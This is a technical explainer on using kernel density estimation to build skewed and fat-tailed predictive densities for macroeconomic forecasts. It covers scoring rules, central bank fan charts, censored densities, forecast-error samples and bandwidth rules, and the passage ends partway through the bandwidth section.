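# Kernel estimation of predictive densities for skewed and fat-tailed macroeconomic forecasts

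## What is a predictive density, and what does a Gaussian one miss?

A predictive density is the probability distribution that a forecaster assigns to a future value, such as next year's inflation or growth in gross domestic product (GDP), given the information available today. Central banks, finance ministries and commercial forecasters use these densities to convey how sure they are of a forecast and how wrong it could be. Most of them choose the density's shape in advance, usually the Gaussian, the bell-shaped normal distribution that is completely determined by its mean and variance.

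Kernel estimation instead derives the shape of the curve from a set of numbers, either past data or artificial outcomes from a simulation model. The curve may then be skewed or give extreme outcomes more probability than a Gaussian would. How useful this flexibility is depends on how much a Gaussian density misses and how well forecasters can measure the missing part from a few decades of quarterly data.

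### From one number to a distribution

A point forecast is a single number, such as 2% growth next year. An interval forecast gives a range and the probability that the outcome will fall within it. A density forecast gives the probability of every range, so readers can get any interval or point forecast they need from it. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast is, in quarters unless stated otherwise. It varies in some surveys. *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts* (Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2019) explains that panelists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters give probabilities each quarter for the current calendar year and the next, so the horizon shrinks as the year goes on.

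Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability of an outcome at or below $x$, and $f(x)$ the corresponding density. The $p$-quantile is the value of $x$ at which $F(x)=p$. The median is the 0.5-quantile, and the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles bound an equal-tailed 90% interval. The best single-number summary of a density depends on how errors are penalised. The mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting*). The choice makes no difference for a Gaussian, whose mean, median and peak coincide, but it matters for a skewed density, where they differ.

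Two standardised moments describe the departures from the Gaussian that matter here. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\text{skewness}=\frac{E[(Y-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3},\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac{E[(Y-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

Skewness is zero for any symmetric distribution and negative when the left tail is longer. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian, so forecasters usually quote excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. Positive excess kurtosis generally goes with fat tails, which put more probability on extreme outcomes than a Gaussian with the same variance does.

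### Why the Gaussian is the default

Many macroeconomic forecasting models are linear, and a linear model with Gaussian shocks and known coefficients can only produce Gaussian forecasts. Take the simplest case, in which growth $y_t$ drifts back towards its average $\mu$:

$$y_{t+1}-\mu=\rho\,(y_t-\mu)+\varepsilon_{t+1},\qquad \varepsilon_{t+1}\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The coefficient $\rho$ sets how much of this quarter's deviation from $\mu$ carries over to the next. Running the equation forward $h$ quarters gives a Gaussian density with mean $\mu+\rho^h(y_t-\mu)$ and variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho^2+\dots+\rho^{2(h-1)})$. A slump today moves the centre of the forecast, but it cannot widen the density, because $y_t$ does not appear in the variance, or skew it, because a Gaussian is always symmetric.

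A Gaussian density is practical because it has only two parameters, which is about as many as a short record of forecast errors can support. Mitchell and Weale (2022) note in *Censored Density Forecasts* that the Bank of England has estimated its error distributions from just 40 past errors. The Gaussian also has some theoretical support. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent shocks is approximately Gaussian, and a year's growth adds up the decisions of millions of households and firms. But the theorem requires the shocks to be close to independent, with none of them dominating. A banking crisis or a pandemic hits everyone in the same quarter, and the distribution of the sum then takes the shape of the common shock's distribution.

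### Two regimes for growth

An invented example puts numbers on the loss. Suppose that growth over the next year comes from one of two regimes. With probability 0.85 the economy is in normal times and growth is Gaussian with mean 2.5% and standard deviation 1.5. With probability 0.15 it falls into a slump, where the mean is −2% and the standard deviation 2.5. The predictive density is the weighted sum of the two curves:

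$$f(x)=0.85\,\phi(x;\,2.5,\,1.5^2)+0.15\,\phi(x;\,-2,\,2.5^2),$$

where $\phi(x;m,s^2)$ is the Gaussian density with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Its mean is $0.85\times2.5-0.15\times2\approx1.8$. Its variance has one part from the spread inside each regime, 2.85, and another from the distance between the two regimes, 2.58, which together give a standard deviation of 2.3. Skewness is −1.2 and kurtosis 5.1. The curve has only one peak, near 2.5, with a long low shoulder to its left.

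A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the two-regime density lowers the chance of growth below −4% from 3.2% to 0.6%, or from about once in 31 years to once in 160. But it overstates the chance of mild contractions, so the chance of growth below zero rises from 16% to 22%. The chance of growth above 6% also rises, from under 1% to 3.7%, because a Gaussian can only account for a deep left tail by widening on both sides.

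The Gaussian's 90% interval runs from −2.0 to 5.7. If outcomes come from the two regimes, 91% of them fall inside the interval, 7.6% below it and 1.5% above it. A forecaster who checked only how often outcomes fall inside the interval would think the Gaussian was very well calibrated, and would not notice that outcomes fall below the interval about five times as often as above it.

A policymaker needs only the mean of the density if losses rise with the square of the deviation from target and policy shifts growth by a known amount. The rest of the density matters when costs rise sharply beyond a threshold. Suppose a government has guaranteed bank loans and expects to pay out 10 billion in any year when growth falls below −4%. The expected cost is 318 million under the two-regime density and 62 million under the Gaussian. A treasury that sizes its contingency reserve for the worst year in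 twenty would plan for growth of −3.1% under the two-regime density and −2.0% under the Gaussian. Bank capital requirements, stress tests and deposit insurance premiums also depend on the probability of very bad outcomes, as does a central bank's choice to cut interest rates early as insurance against a slump.

### Judging a density after the event

Nobody ever observes the true density, only one outcome from it, so forecasters judge densities by averaging over many outcomes. The log score of a density $f$ when the outcome is $y$ is

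$$\text{LogS}(f,y)=\ln f(y).$$

Higher is better: the forecaster earns more for having put more probability density on what then happened. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2dx,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}$ equals 1 when $x$ is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. Lower is better: the score measures how far the forecast probability lies from the outcome, in the units of the variable, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error. Both are strictly proper, as Petropoulos and colleagues put it, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution that he or she believes.

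The probability integral transform (PIT) is a diagnostic and has no better or worse direction:

$$u=F(y).$$

The probability integral transform (PIT) records where in the forecast distribution the outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall below the 10% quantile a tenth of the time, below the 20% quantile a fifth of the time and so on, and a histogram of the PITs is flat. A hump in the middle means that the densities were too wide, a U shape that they were too narrow, and a slope that they were off-centre. A flat histogram is only weak evidence of a good forecast, because someone who ignored all news and issued the long-run distribution of growth every quarter would also get one. When forecasts are made several quarters ahead, their errors overlap, so successive PITs are correlated even for a perfect forecaster, and any formal test has to allow for this.

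The two scores need not agree, and the two-regime economy shows where they part.

| Growth outcome | Log score, two-regime | Log score, Gaussian | CRPS, two-regime | CRPS, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −1.47 | −1.81 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| −1% | −3.30 | −2.50 | 2.07 | 1.77 |
| −4% | −4.05 | −4.89 | 4.68 | 4.52 |

In an ordinary year the two-regime density does better on both scores, because it is more concentrated around 2.5. In a mild contraction the Gaussian does better on both. At −4% the two-regime density has the better log score, because its curve is more than twice as high there, but the Gaussian has a slightly better CRPS. This is because the Gaussian has more probability at middling and low growth, from about −1% to 3%, and in the integral that range outweighs the two-regime density's extra mass further down. Averaged over many years in an economy that has these two regimes,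 the two-regime density does better on both the log score (−2.15 against −2.27) and the CRPS (1.24 against 1.26). The CRPS gap is only 2%, which would be hard to detect with a few decades of data. A tie on CRPS therefore does not show that two densities have the same tails.

### How central banks draw their bands

Central banks mostly measure uncertainty by looking at how wrong they or others have been before. Ganics and colleagues describe the US version. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, began adding measures of uncertainty to its projections in March 2017. They rest on the root mean squared error of past point forecasts $\hat y$ by private and government forecasters, taken separately at each horizon over a rolling window of twenty years:

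$$\text{RMSE}_h=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl(y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h|t}\bigr)^2}.$$

The band extends one RMSE on either side of the forecast, so it is symmetric. Under a Gaussian it covers 68% of outcomes, which the committee rounds to "approximately 70". Readers can easily confuse this band with the "range" in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), which runs from the lowest participant's projection to the highest. The range measures how much participants disagree, so it would be zero if they all projected 2% growth, even though actual growth could be different.

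The European Central Bank has used a range of twice the mean absolute error, equivalent to a 57.5% interval. Mitchell and Weale report that such calculations generally assume Gaussian errors. The Reserve Bank of Australia instead takes its intervals directly from the quantiles of its past errors, without assuming a shape for their distribution.

The Bank of England went furthest towards publishing a full density. Its fan charts, which date from the 1990s, surround the central projection with bands of fading colour, and behind them is a two-piece normal distribution. This joins the left half of one Gaussian to the right half of another at a common peak $\mu$:

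$$f(x)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),\qquad \sigma_i=\sigma_1 \text{ if } x<\mu,\ \ \sigma_2 \text{ if } x\ge\mu.$$

When $\sigma_1$ exceeds $\sigma_2$, the density is skewed to the left. The bank's Monetary Policy Committee can therefore express downside risk, but each tail still thins out at the Gaussian rate. Skewness cannot go beyond about ±1 and excess kurtosis cannot exceed 0.87, the values for half a Gaussian, so this form cannot reproduce the two-regime density above, which has skewness of −1.2 and excess kurtosis of 2.1. The bank's forecast record can also be misleading, because the central line is the peak of the density. When the density is skewed to the left, average growth falls below the peak even if the committee has judged everything correctly. In the two-regime economy the shortfall would be about 0.65 points a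 year.

The committee has since stopped using the dial. A review by Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, recommended that the bank retire the fan chart. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions to this and other proposals from academics and market economists. The bank kept the chart "for now" but changed what it shows. According to Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, the fans would show past forecast errors and the committee would describe the balance of risks in words. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November follows this approach. The bank sets the width of each fan from errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, and aims for outturns to fall inside the fan 90 times out of 100.

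The bank now uses scenarios to show the asymmetry. For the end of 2027, the same report puts inflation at 4.0% in the central projection, 5.5% in an adverse scenario and 3.6% in one with weaker demand. These numbers lean upwards, but they have no probabilities attached, so they do not form a density and nobody can score them. At the worst moments the bank has withdrawn even the fan chart. Taylor recalls in *Central reservations* that in May 2020 the bank replaced both the chart and the central projection with a single "illustrative scenario".

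*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the fan charts for inflation were relatively well calibrated and those for GDP growth less so. Mitchell and Weale analysed the growth errors.

### Outliers and censored densities

Mitchell and Weale collected two sets of forecast errors, each error being the outturn minus the forecast. The first set has 84 errors by the Monetary Policy Committee in forecasting UK growth two years ahead, for outturns between late 1999 and the third quarter of 2020. The second has 163 errors by Federal Reserve staff in forecasting US growth one year ahead, for 1974 to 2014. Mitchell and Weale fitted a two-piece version of Student's $t$ distribution, which adds a parameter for tail thickness, the degrees of freedom, to the two-piece normal. Fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails, and a very large number gives back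 the Gaussian shape.

Neither set of errors looked Gaussian. The UK errors were strongly skewed to the left, with misses of up to 8 points in the recession of 2008–09, and their estimated degrees of freedom before the pandemic were only about 2.4. The US errors were close to symmetric, but their estimate was still only 3.3. Short samples can produce such low estimates by chance, so Mitchell and Weale simulated samples of 76 Gaussian but overlapping errors, the length of the UK record before the pandemic. The estimate was 7 or lower in 5% of the simulations, and both the UK and US estimates are well below 7.

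The two-piece normal fitted the UK errors poorly. Its left side had to be so wide to cover a handful of crisis quarters that about 80% of its probability fell below the peak. This distorted the forecast for ordinary quarters. Unexpectedly, having too little probability in the centre, where most errors were, became a bigger problem than having too little in the extremes.

Mitchell and Weale's remedy is to model the middle of the distribution and only count the outcomes outside it. In a censored density, the forecaster fixes the share of outcomes that fall outside, at 10% following the Bank of England's practice or 30% following the Federal Reserve's, and makes no claim about how they are distributed. An error of −8 and an error of −20 then have the same influence on the fit, since each is counted only as being in the left tail. The limits of the middle region and the fitted curve depend on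 each other. Ordinary maximum likelihood fails here because it can shrink the curve to a spike on one observation, treat the rest as censored, and drive the likelihood to infinity. They instead fit the curve with the limits held fixed, compute the shortest interval that holds 90% (or 70%) of the new curve's probability, take its ends as the new limits, and repeat until the limits stop moving.

Censoring makes the estimates much more stable. When the pandemic quarters are added to the UK sample, the standard deviation of an ordinary Gaussian fitted to the errors rises from 1.98 to 3.20, while that of the censored Gaussian rises from 1.32 to 1.43. Because the Federal Reserve releases staff forecasts with a five-year lag, Mitchell and Weale added one invented error of −20 to the US sample as a stand-in for 2020. The ordinary standard deviation rose from 2.88 to 3.25 and the censored one from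 2.16 to 2.21. Censoring also removes much of the apparent skewness. In the pre-pandemic UK sample, it lowers the share of the two-piece normal lying below its peak from roughly 80% to 61%, which hints that a few episodes may account for a good part of the asymmetry in macroeconomic densities.

They then tested the densities out of sample, on UK outturns from 2005 to 2020. A Gaussian fitted to all the errors available at each date failed a joint test of shape and coverage (p = 0.04) because it overstated the uncertainty. The censored Gaussian passed (p = 0.55). The committee's own fan charts, which include its judgement, failed at the 10% level (p = 0.07), again because the wrong share of outturns fell outside the 90% band. Standard practice did better on US data. A plain Gaussian failed when fitted to the whole past record but passed (p = 0.49) on a rolling twenty-year window, which the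 Federal Reserve uses. So a Gaussian band can be good enough for the middle of the distribution if old crises drop out of the sample soon enough.

Censoring also has drawbacks. The estimated shape of the density depends on how much the forecaster censors. The remaining US errors look Gaussian when 30% are set aside, but still need fat tails when 10% are. If the economy has become permanently more volatile, a censored density will be slow to reflect the change, because the new large errors count as outliers until they exceed the set share. The Bank of England's current method, which deletes the pandemic errors, is cruder still, because it discards both the frequency and the size of extreme errors, while censoring preserves their frequency.

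A censored density is least useful for the decisions that made the tail worth modelling. In the two-regime economy, growth of −4% lies outside the central 90%. A correctly fitted censored density would give a 10% chance of growth outside its limits but would not divide that chance between the two tails, so the probability of growth below −4% could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The government with the loan guarantees could then put its expected bill anywhere from nothing to a billion.

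## How does a kernel estimator turn numbers into a density?

A kernel density estimate describes the tail that a censored density leaves unspecified. The forecaster places a small smooth bump on each number in a set and averages the bumps, so the curve is high where the numbers are close together and low where they are sparse. The curve can have several peaks. But its height at any point depends on the few numbers nearby, and in the tail of a macroeconomic record there may be only one.

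### From boxes to bumps

Suppose a forecaster has $n$ numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and wants to estimate the density at a point $y$. The simplest method is to count how many lie within a distance $h$ of $y$, then divide by $n$ and by the width of the window, $2h$. This is the same as placing a box of width $2h$ and height $1/(2nh)$ on each number and adding up the boxes. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, traces the idea to Fix and Hodges (1951). Unlike a histogram, this estimate does not depend on where bins start, but it jumps at the edge of every box.

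In 1956 Rosenblatt, in *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function*, replaced the box with a general weight function. In today's notation the estimator is

$$\hat f(y)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{y-x_i}{h}\right).$$

The kernel $K$ sets the shape of each bump and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. (The previous section used $h$ for the horizon; from here on the horizon is $k$.) If $K is never negative and the area under it is one, the same is true of $\hat f$, so the estimate is a density. It is also as smooth as the kernel. The method's other founding paper is Parzen (1962), *On Estimation of a Probability Density Function and Mode*, and econometricians also call the method the Parzen–Rosenblatt window.

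Two common kernels are

$$K_{\text{Gauss}}(u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-u^2/2},\qquad K_{\text{Epan}}(u)=\tfrac34(1-u^2)\ \text{ for } |u|\le1,\ \text{ and 0 otherwise.}$$

The Gaussian bump never reaches zero. The Epanechnikov bump is an upside-down parabola that reaches zero at a distance $h$ from its centre. The positions of the bumps determine the overall shape of the estimate, so using a Gaussian kernel does not make the estimate Gaussian.

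Rosenblatt also proved that every density estimate of this general type is biased. If an estimate were unbiased at every point, the area under it between $a$ and $b$ would be an unbiased estimate of the probability of that interval. The only unbiased estimate of that probability that treats all observations alike is the share of the sample falling between $a$ and $b$. That share jumps as the interval widens, whereas the area under a density changes continuously.

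The size of the bias depends on how sharply the true density $f$ bends. Zambom and Dias (2012), in *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics*, derive the standard approximations for independent observations:

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{h^2}{2}\,\mu_2(K)\,f''(y),\qquad \text{variance}\approx\frac{R(K)\,f(y)}{nh},$$

where $\mu_2(K)$ is the variance of the kernel and $R(K)$ the area under its square. At a peak $f''$ is negative, so the estimate is too low on average. Far out in a tail $f''$ is positive, and the estimate is too high. A narrower bandwidth reduces the bias but raises the variance, because fewer observations then contribute at each point.

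Squaring the bias, adding the variance and integrating over all $y$ gives the mean integrated squared error, which measures how far the whole curve is from the true density. At the best bandwidth, the kernel affects this error only through the factor $[\mu_2(K)^2R(K)^4]^{1/5}$. Among kernels that are themselves densities, the Epanechnikov makes this factor smallest, and the Gaussian's is only 4% larger. *Selected Topics in Statistical Computing* (2020) puts the Gaussian kernel's efficiency at 0.9512, so it needs about 5% more observations to be as accurate as the Epanechnikov. A poorly chosen bandwidth can increase the error much more. Under the same approximation, doubling the best bandwidth multiplies the error by 3.6, and halving it multiplies the error by 1.6. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that many practitioners accept the Gaussian kernel's small loss of accuracy because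 its curves look smoother.

This comparison mostly reflects accuracy in the centre of the distribution. Squared errors are largest where the density is high, so a kernel can estimate the tails poorly and still score well overall.

### Eight forecast errors

This example uses eight invented errors in forecasting growth, each equal to actual growth minus the forecast, in percentage points: −4.0, −1.5, −0.8, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. Their mean is −0.475 and their standard deviation is 1.67. The kernel is Gaussian and the bandwidth is 0.8.

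The density at −4.5 comes almost entirely from the nearest error, −4.0, which is 0.5 points, or 0.625 bandwidths, away. The kernel's height at that distance is 0.328. The next nearest error, −1.5, is 3.75 bandwidths away and adds 0.0004, and the other six add almost nothing. Dividing the total by $nh=6.4$ gives a density of 0.051. The point 3.55 is as far above the mean as −4.5 is below it, but its nearest error, 1.2, is almost three bandwidths away, so the density there is 0.001. A Gaussian fitted to the same errors gives 0.013 at both points.

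| Density estimate | At −4.5 | At 0.3 | At 3.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, $h=0.8$ | 0.051 | 0.281 | 0.001 |
| Epanechnikov kernel, bumps of equal spread | 0.048 | 0.270 | 0 |
| Gaussian kernel, $h=0.4$ | 0.057 | 0.330 | below 0.001 |
| Gaussian kernel, $h=1.6$ | 0.039 | 0.189 | 0.030 |
| Fitted Gaussian | 0.013 | 0.214 | 0.013 |

In the column for 0.3, close to the main peak, changing the kernel's shape moves the density by only 0.011, while halving or doubling the bandwidth moves it by 0.05 to 0.09. The shape matters more at 3.55, because the Epanechnikov estimate is exactly zero above 3.0 and below −5.8. An error of 3.55 would therefore give the forecaster a log score of minus infinity.

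With $h=0.8$ the kernel curve has two peaks, a high one near 0.3 and a low one near −4.0, with a dip between them at about −2.9. Under this curve the chance of an error below −3 is 11.6%, against 6.6% under the fitted Gaussian. The low peak comes entirely from one observation, the −4.0, so it is weak evidence of two regimes like the normal times and slumps of the earlier example. The density at −4.5 is 0.051, but it would be below 0.0001 without that observation and 0.011 if the error had been −3.0 instead. The observation also widens the fitted Gaussian, raising its standard deviation from 0.95 to 1.67, but it doesn't add a second peak that could be mistaken for another regime.

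Smoothing also changes the variance and skewness. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimated density has the same mean and third moment around the mean as the data, but its variance is larger by $h^2$. Skewness therefore shrinks towards zero, from −1.19 in the eight errors to −0.84 in the density. Most of the skewness comes from the error of −4.0, as the other seven errors have a skewness of only −0.37.

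Silverman illustrated the method with seven points and warned that a sample so small is not usually enough to estimate a density. The same is true of eight points, and some of the error records that forecasters use are not much longer.

### Four kinds of input

Macroeconomic forecasters apply kernels to several kinds of numbers, and a slightly more general formula covers them:

$$\hat f(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{h}\,K\!\left(\frac{y-x_i}{h}\right),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1.$$

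Equal weights of $1/n$ give back the ordinary estimator.

| Input | How many numbers | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past forecast errors at one horizon | About 10 to 160 | Usually equal |
| Past data weighted by likeness to the present | Up to a few hundred quarters, often far fewer in effect | Larger for quarters that resemble today |
| Simulated draws from a model | Thousands | Usually equal |
| Quantile forecasts | A handful, such as four | None until the forecaster has joined them into a distribution |

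Sample size therefore means different things for past forecast errors and simulated draws. If the true chance of a slump is 3%, the share of slumps among 40 independent past errors has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the chance itself. Among 10,000 simulated draws, the standard error is 0.17 points, but this measures only how precisely the draws reproduce the model's probability of a slump. The forecaster has typically estimated the model from the same few decades of data, and more draws cannot correct a wrong model.

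Past data weighted by their similarity to the present fall between these extremes. A quarterly series that starts in 1960 has about 265 observations, but if the weights concentrate on 30 quarters that resembled the current one, the estimate of the tail may again depend on one or two of them.

*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) describes a method in which the forecaster runs a model forward from many starting points close to the current state and smooths the resulting draws with a Gaussian kernel. Central banks more often generate draws by feeding random shocks into a model. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, report that Norway's central bank and the staff of the Federal Reserve Board both make fan charts this way. Forecasters do not always need to turn the draws into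 a density. Akram, Binning and Maih (2016) read the probability of an event, such as two consecutive quarters of falling output, directly from the draws behind a fan chart. A log score does require smoothing, because it uses the height of the density at a single point.

Quantile forecasts must be turned into a full distribution before a kernel estimator can be used, because they mark positions on a distribution and are not a sample from it. *Quantile Factor Models* (2019), for example, builds growth and inflation densities from forecasts of the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles, using the latest 120 observations each time. Centering equal kernels on those four values would put a quarter of the probability around the 5% quantile, although only 5% should lie below it. Once the forecaster has a full distribution, they can draw a sample from it and smooth that sample.

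### Smoothing past forecast errors

Past errors are the simplest input, since they require no model of the economy and suit forecasts that rest partly on judgement. For a horizon of $k$ quarters, the forecaster collects the errors $e_i$ of earlier forecasts made $k$ quarters ahead and adds each one to today's forecast $\hat y$. The density is then

$$\hat f_k(y)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{y-\hat y-e_i}{h}\right).$$

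The errors should come from actual forecasts. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, warn against using a model's residuals (its errors on the data it was fitted to) because these tend to be smaller than actual forecast errors. Residuals don't include the errors caused by badly estimated coefficients or a wrong choice of model.

Forecast errors made one quarter ahead and two years ahead generally do not belong in the same sample. One reason is that a forecast of growth over four quarters, made when data for two of them are already published, can be wrong only about the other two. Tulip and Wallace (2012), in *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts*, found that this explains much of the widening in fan charts for Australian growth. However, separating horizons leaves fewer errors in each sample. Only 24 of the Reserve Bank of Australia's (RBA's)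 forecasts in their sample reached eight quarters ahead.

According to Reifschneider and Tulip, the Federal Reserve bases its error bands on an average over up to six sources at each horizon, including its own staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two private surveys. Averaging protects against an unrepresentative forecaster but adds less information than it seems to, because a crisis surprises all the forecasters at once. If six forecasters' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, together they would give an estimate of the average error about as precise as one from 1.1 independent forecasters.

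Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, used even less data, only the 11 latest annual forecast errors by the International Monetary Fund for each country, variable and horizon. With so few errors, an interval for next year can by chance be narrower than one for this year. They prevented this by averaging the widths at neighbouring horizons whenever the shorter horizon had the wider interval.

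Leaving the errors as they are corrects for past bias, because the density's mean is then the forecast plus the average past error. With the eight errors above, a growth forecast of 2% would give a density with a mean of about 1.5%. Lee and Scholtes recommend this correction when the forecasting method is biased. The alternative is to subtract the average error from each $e_i$ first, which keeps the mean at 2% and treats the past bias as due to chance.

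Central banks have mostly kept the published forecast at the centre. Reifschneider and Tulip found that US growth forecasts made eight quarters ahead were on average 0.8 points too high in 1996–2015, but this was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.45). Tulip and Wallace found a similar miss of 0.71 points for Australia that was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but did not correct for it. They reasoned that past misses were either random or systematic, and that forecasters would learn from the systematic ones. This argument is less convincing for interest rates. US forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate made 13 quarters ahead were on average 1.8 points too high (p = 0.02), and Reifschneider and Tulip trace the tendency to overpredict to the mid-1980s.

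Bias is also hard to separate from skewness in a short record. The eight errors average −0.475, but without the −4.0 they average +0.03. Subtracting the mean would therefore shift the density for ordinary quarters up by almost half a point because of one slump.

Becker and colleagues make their intervals symmetric by using the size of each error and ignoring its sign. They rank the 11 absolute errors from smallest to largest. The 80% interval extends above and below the forecast by the ninth error, and the 50% interval by the sixth. This assumes that misses in either direction are equally likely. They had tried signed errors on data up to 2012, but coverage was generally worse, in some cases by about ten percentage points. With so few errors, a 50% interval built from signed errors can even exclude the forecast itself.

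The kernel equivalent is to add a mirror image of every error. For the eight errors, this would remove the skewness and give a density of 0.026 at both −4.5 and 4.5. On data for 2013–2023, the symmetric intervals had coverage close to the intended levels. In 24 comparisons with autoregressive models, which forecast from past values of the data, the intervals were significantly better in four, all for growth at the longer horizons, and never significantly worse. These results suggest caution about estimating skewness from a dozen errors, though intervals at the 50% and 80% levels do not test the far tails.

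Lee and Scholtes show that intervals built from past forecast errors reach the right coverage as the sample grows, even if the forecasting model is wrong. The main condition is that the data are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. In their simulations, the method was fairly robust with more than 120 observations, or 30 years of quarterly data. Even then, the density moves with the forecast but keeps the same shape, so coverage is right only on average across calm and turbulent times. Lloyd argues in *When Growth-at-Risk Hits the Fan* that quantile regression could do better because it lets the shape change with current conditions.

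Reifschneider and Tulip point out that using a twenty-year window that includes the 2007–09 crisis implicitly treats such crises as once-in-twenty-years events. In a kernel density, each forecast error from the crisis adds a bump at full weight until the window moves past it. The bump then disappears, although the risk of a crisis may be no lower.

Some published forecasts use plain percentiles of past errors, while others use smoothed curves. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2013) used percentiles calculated by Tulip and Wallace to add 70% and 90% intervals to the official forecasts. For underlying inflation over 2013, Tulip and Wallace had given a 90% interval of 1.2% to 4.0%, assuming that errors stayed the same size as in the past. Their percentile tables also allow a rough check on the Gaussian. For a Gaussian, the 90th percentile of absolute errors is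 2.4 times the median. For underlying inflation at horizons of up to three quarters, the ratio was between 2.2 and 2.8, so a Gaussian described the errors fairly well up to the 90th percentile. Nineteen years of data provide little evidence about rarer errors.

*Empirical Confidence Intervals for WASDE Forecasts of Corn, Soybean, and Wheat Prices* (Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and Good, 2009) tests kernel smoothing on a short record of errors in the US Department of Agriculture's price forecasts. Before harvest, the department's own intervals for corn and wheat had contained the final price only 46% of the time. The study built its first intervals from 15 yearly errors, then added each new error as it tested the method over 12 years. Before harvest, when the target was 80% coverage, the kernel intervals achieved 82%, against 76% for a fitted logistic distribution and 71% for a histogram of the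 same errors. After harvest, when the target was 90%, the kernel intervals were too wide, with coverage of 95%, and both the logistic (92%) and the histogram (89%) came closer. The journal version, *Empirical confidence intervals for USDA commodity price forecasts* (Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and colleagues, 2011), reports coverage of 77% before harvest and 92% after for the kernel, and 73% and 90% for the logistic. Smoothing probably helped before harvest because it extends the density beyond the largest errors on record. But over 12 years, one extra miss lowers the coverage for a crop by eight points, so these gaps are weak evidence for any one method.

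Garratt, Henckel and Vahey (2019) combined US inflation forecast densities from models with different measures of the output gap (the distance of output from its sustainable level), then reshaped the combined density with a kernel-smoothed distribution function. Over 1990 to 2017, this improved the CRPS by about 10% and the root mean squared error by about as much. The root mean squared error depends only on the point forecast, so much of the gain may have come from moving the centre of the density rather than improving its shape.

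## How should the bandwidth be chosen in a small macroeconomic sample?

The bandwidth of 0.8 for the eight forecast errors was arbitrary. Statisticians have many rules for choosing a bandwidth from the data, and most work well with thousands of independent observations. With 40 or 100 quarters, the rules disagree, and even a sensible bandwidth removes part of the skewness and fat tails that the forecaster is trying to measure.

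### Bias against variance

The average height of a kernel estimate at $y$, over all the samples that might have occurred, is the true density averaged over the neighbourhood of $y$:

$$E\hat f(y)=\int K(u)\,f(y-hu)\,du\approx f(y)-h f'(y)\!\int\! uK(u)\,du+\frac{h^2}{2}f''(y)\!\int\! u^2K(u)\,du.$$

The middle term is zero because the kernel is symmetric. What remains is the bias given earlier, $\tfrac12h^2\mu_2(K)f''(y)$. The variance formula follows from the size of the bumps. Each observation contributes a bump of height up to $K(0)/h$, so its squared contribution averages about $R(K)f(y)/h$, and averaging over $n$ independent observations divides this by $n$. The mean integrated squared error is therefore approximately

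$$\text{AMISE}(h)=\frac{R(K)}{nh}+\frac{h^4}{4}\,\mu_2(K)^2R(f''),\qquad R(f'')=\int f''(y)^2dy.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best bandwidth and the error that goes with it:

$$h^*=\left[\frac{R(K)}{\mu_2(K)^2R(f'')}\right]^{1/5}n^{-1/5},\qquad \text{AMISE}(h^*)=\frac54\left[\mu_2(K)^2R(K)^4R(f'')\right]^{1/5}n^{-4/5}.$$

At this bandwidth, four fifths of the error is variance and one fifth is squared bias. The bandwidth shrinks in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 32 times as many observations. Halving the error takes 2.4 times as many, compared with twice as many for a Gaussian fitted to Gaussian data.

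The formula is also circular because it depends on $R(f'')$, the total curvature of the density the forecaster is trying to estimate. The main rules differ in how they obtain this number.

### Rules and what they assume

Silverman's simplest rule uses the curvature of a Gaussian. With a Gaussian kernel and a sample standard deviation $s$, the bandwidth becomes

$$h=1.06\,s\,n^{-1/5}.$$

A skewed or two-peaked density usually bends more sharply than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, so the rule smooths it too much. Sheather (2004), in *Density Estimation*, reports simulations in which this bandwidth was usually unacceptably large. To reduce the oversmoothing, Silverman recommended a more robust version, $0.9\,A\,n^{-1/5}$, where $A$ is the smaller of $s$ and the interquartile range divided by 1.34. For a Gaussian the two measures of spread are equal, but a few extreme quarters raise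 the standard deviation much more than the interquartile range.

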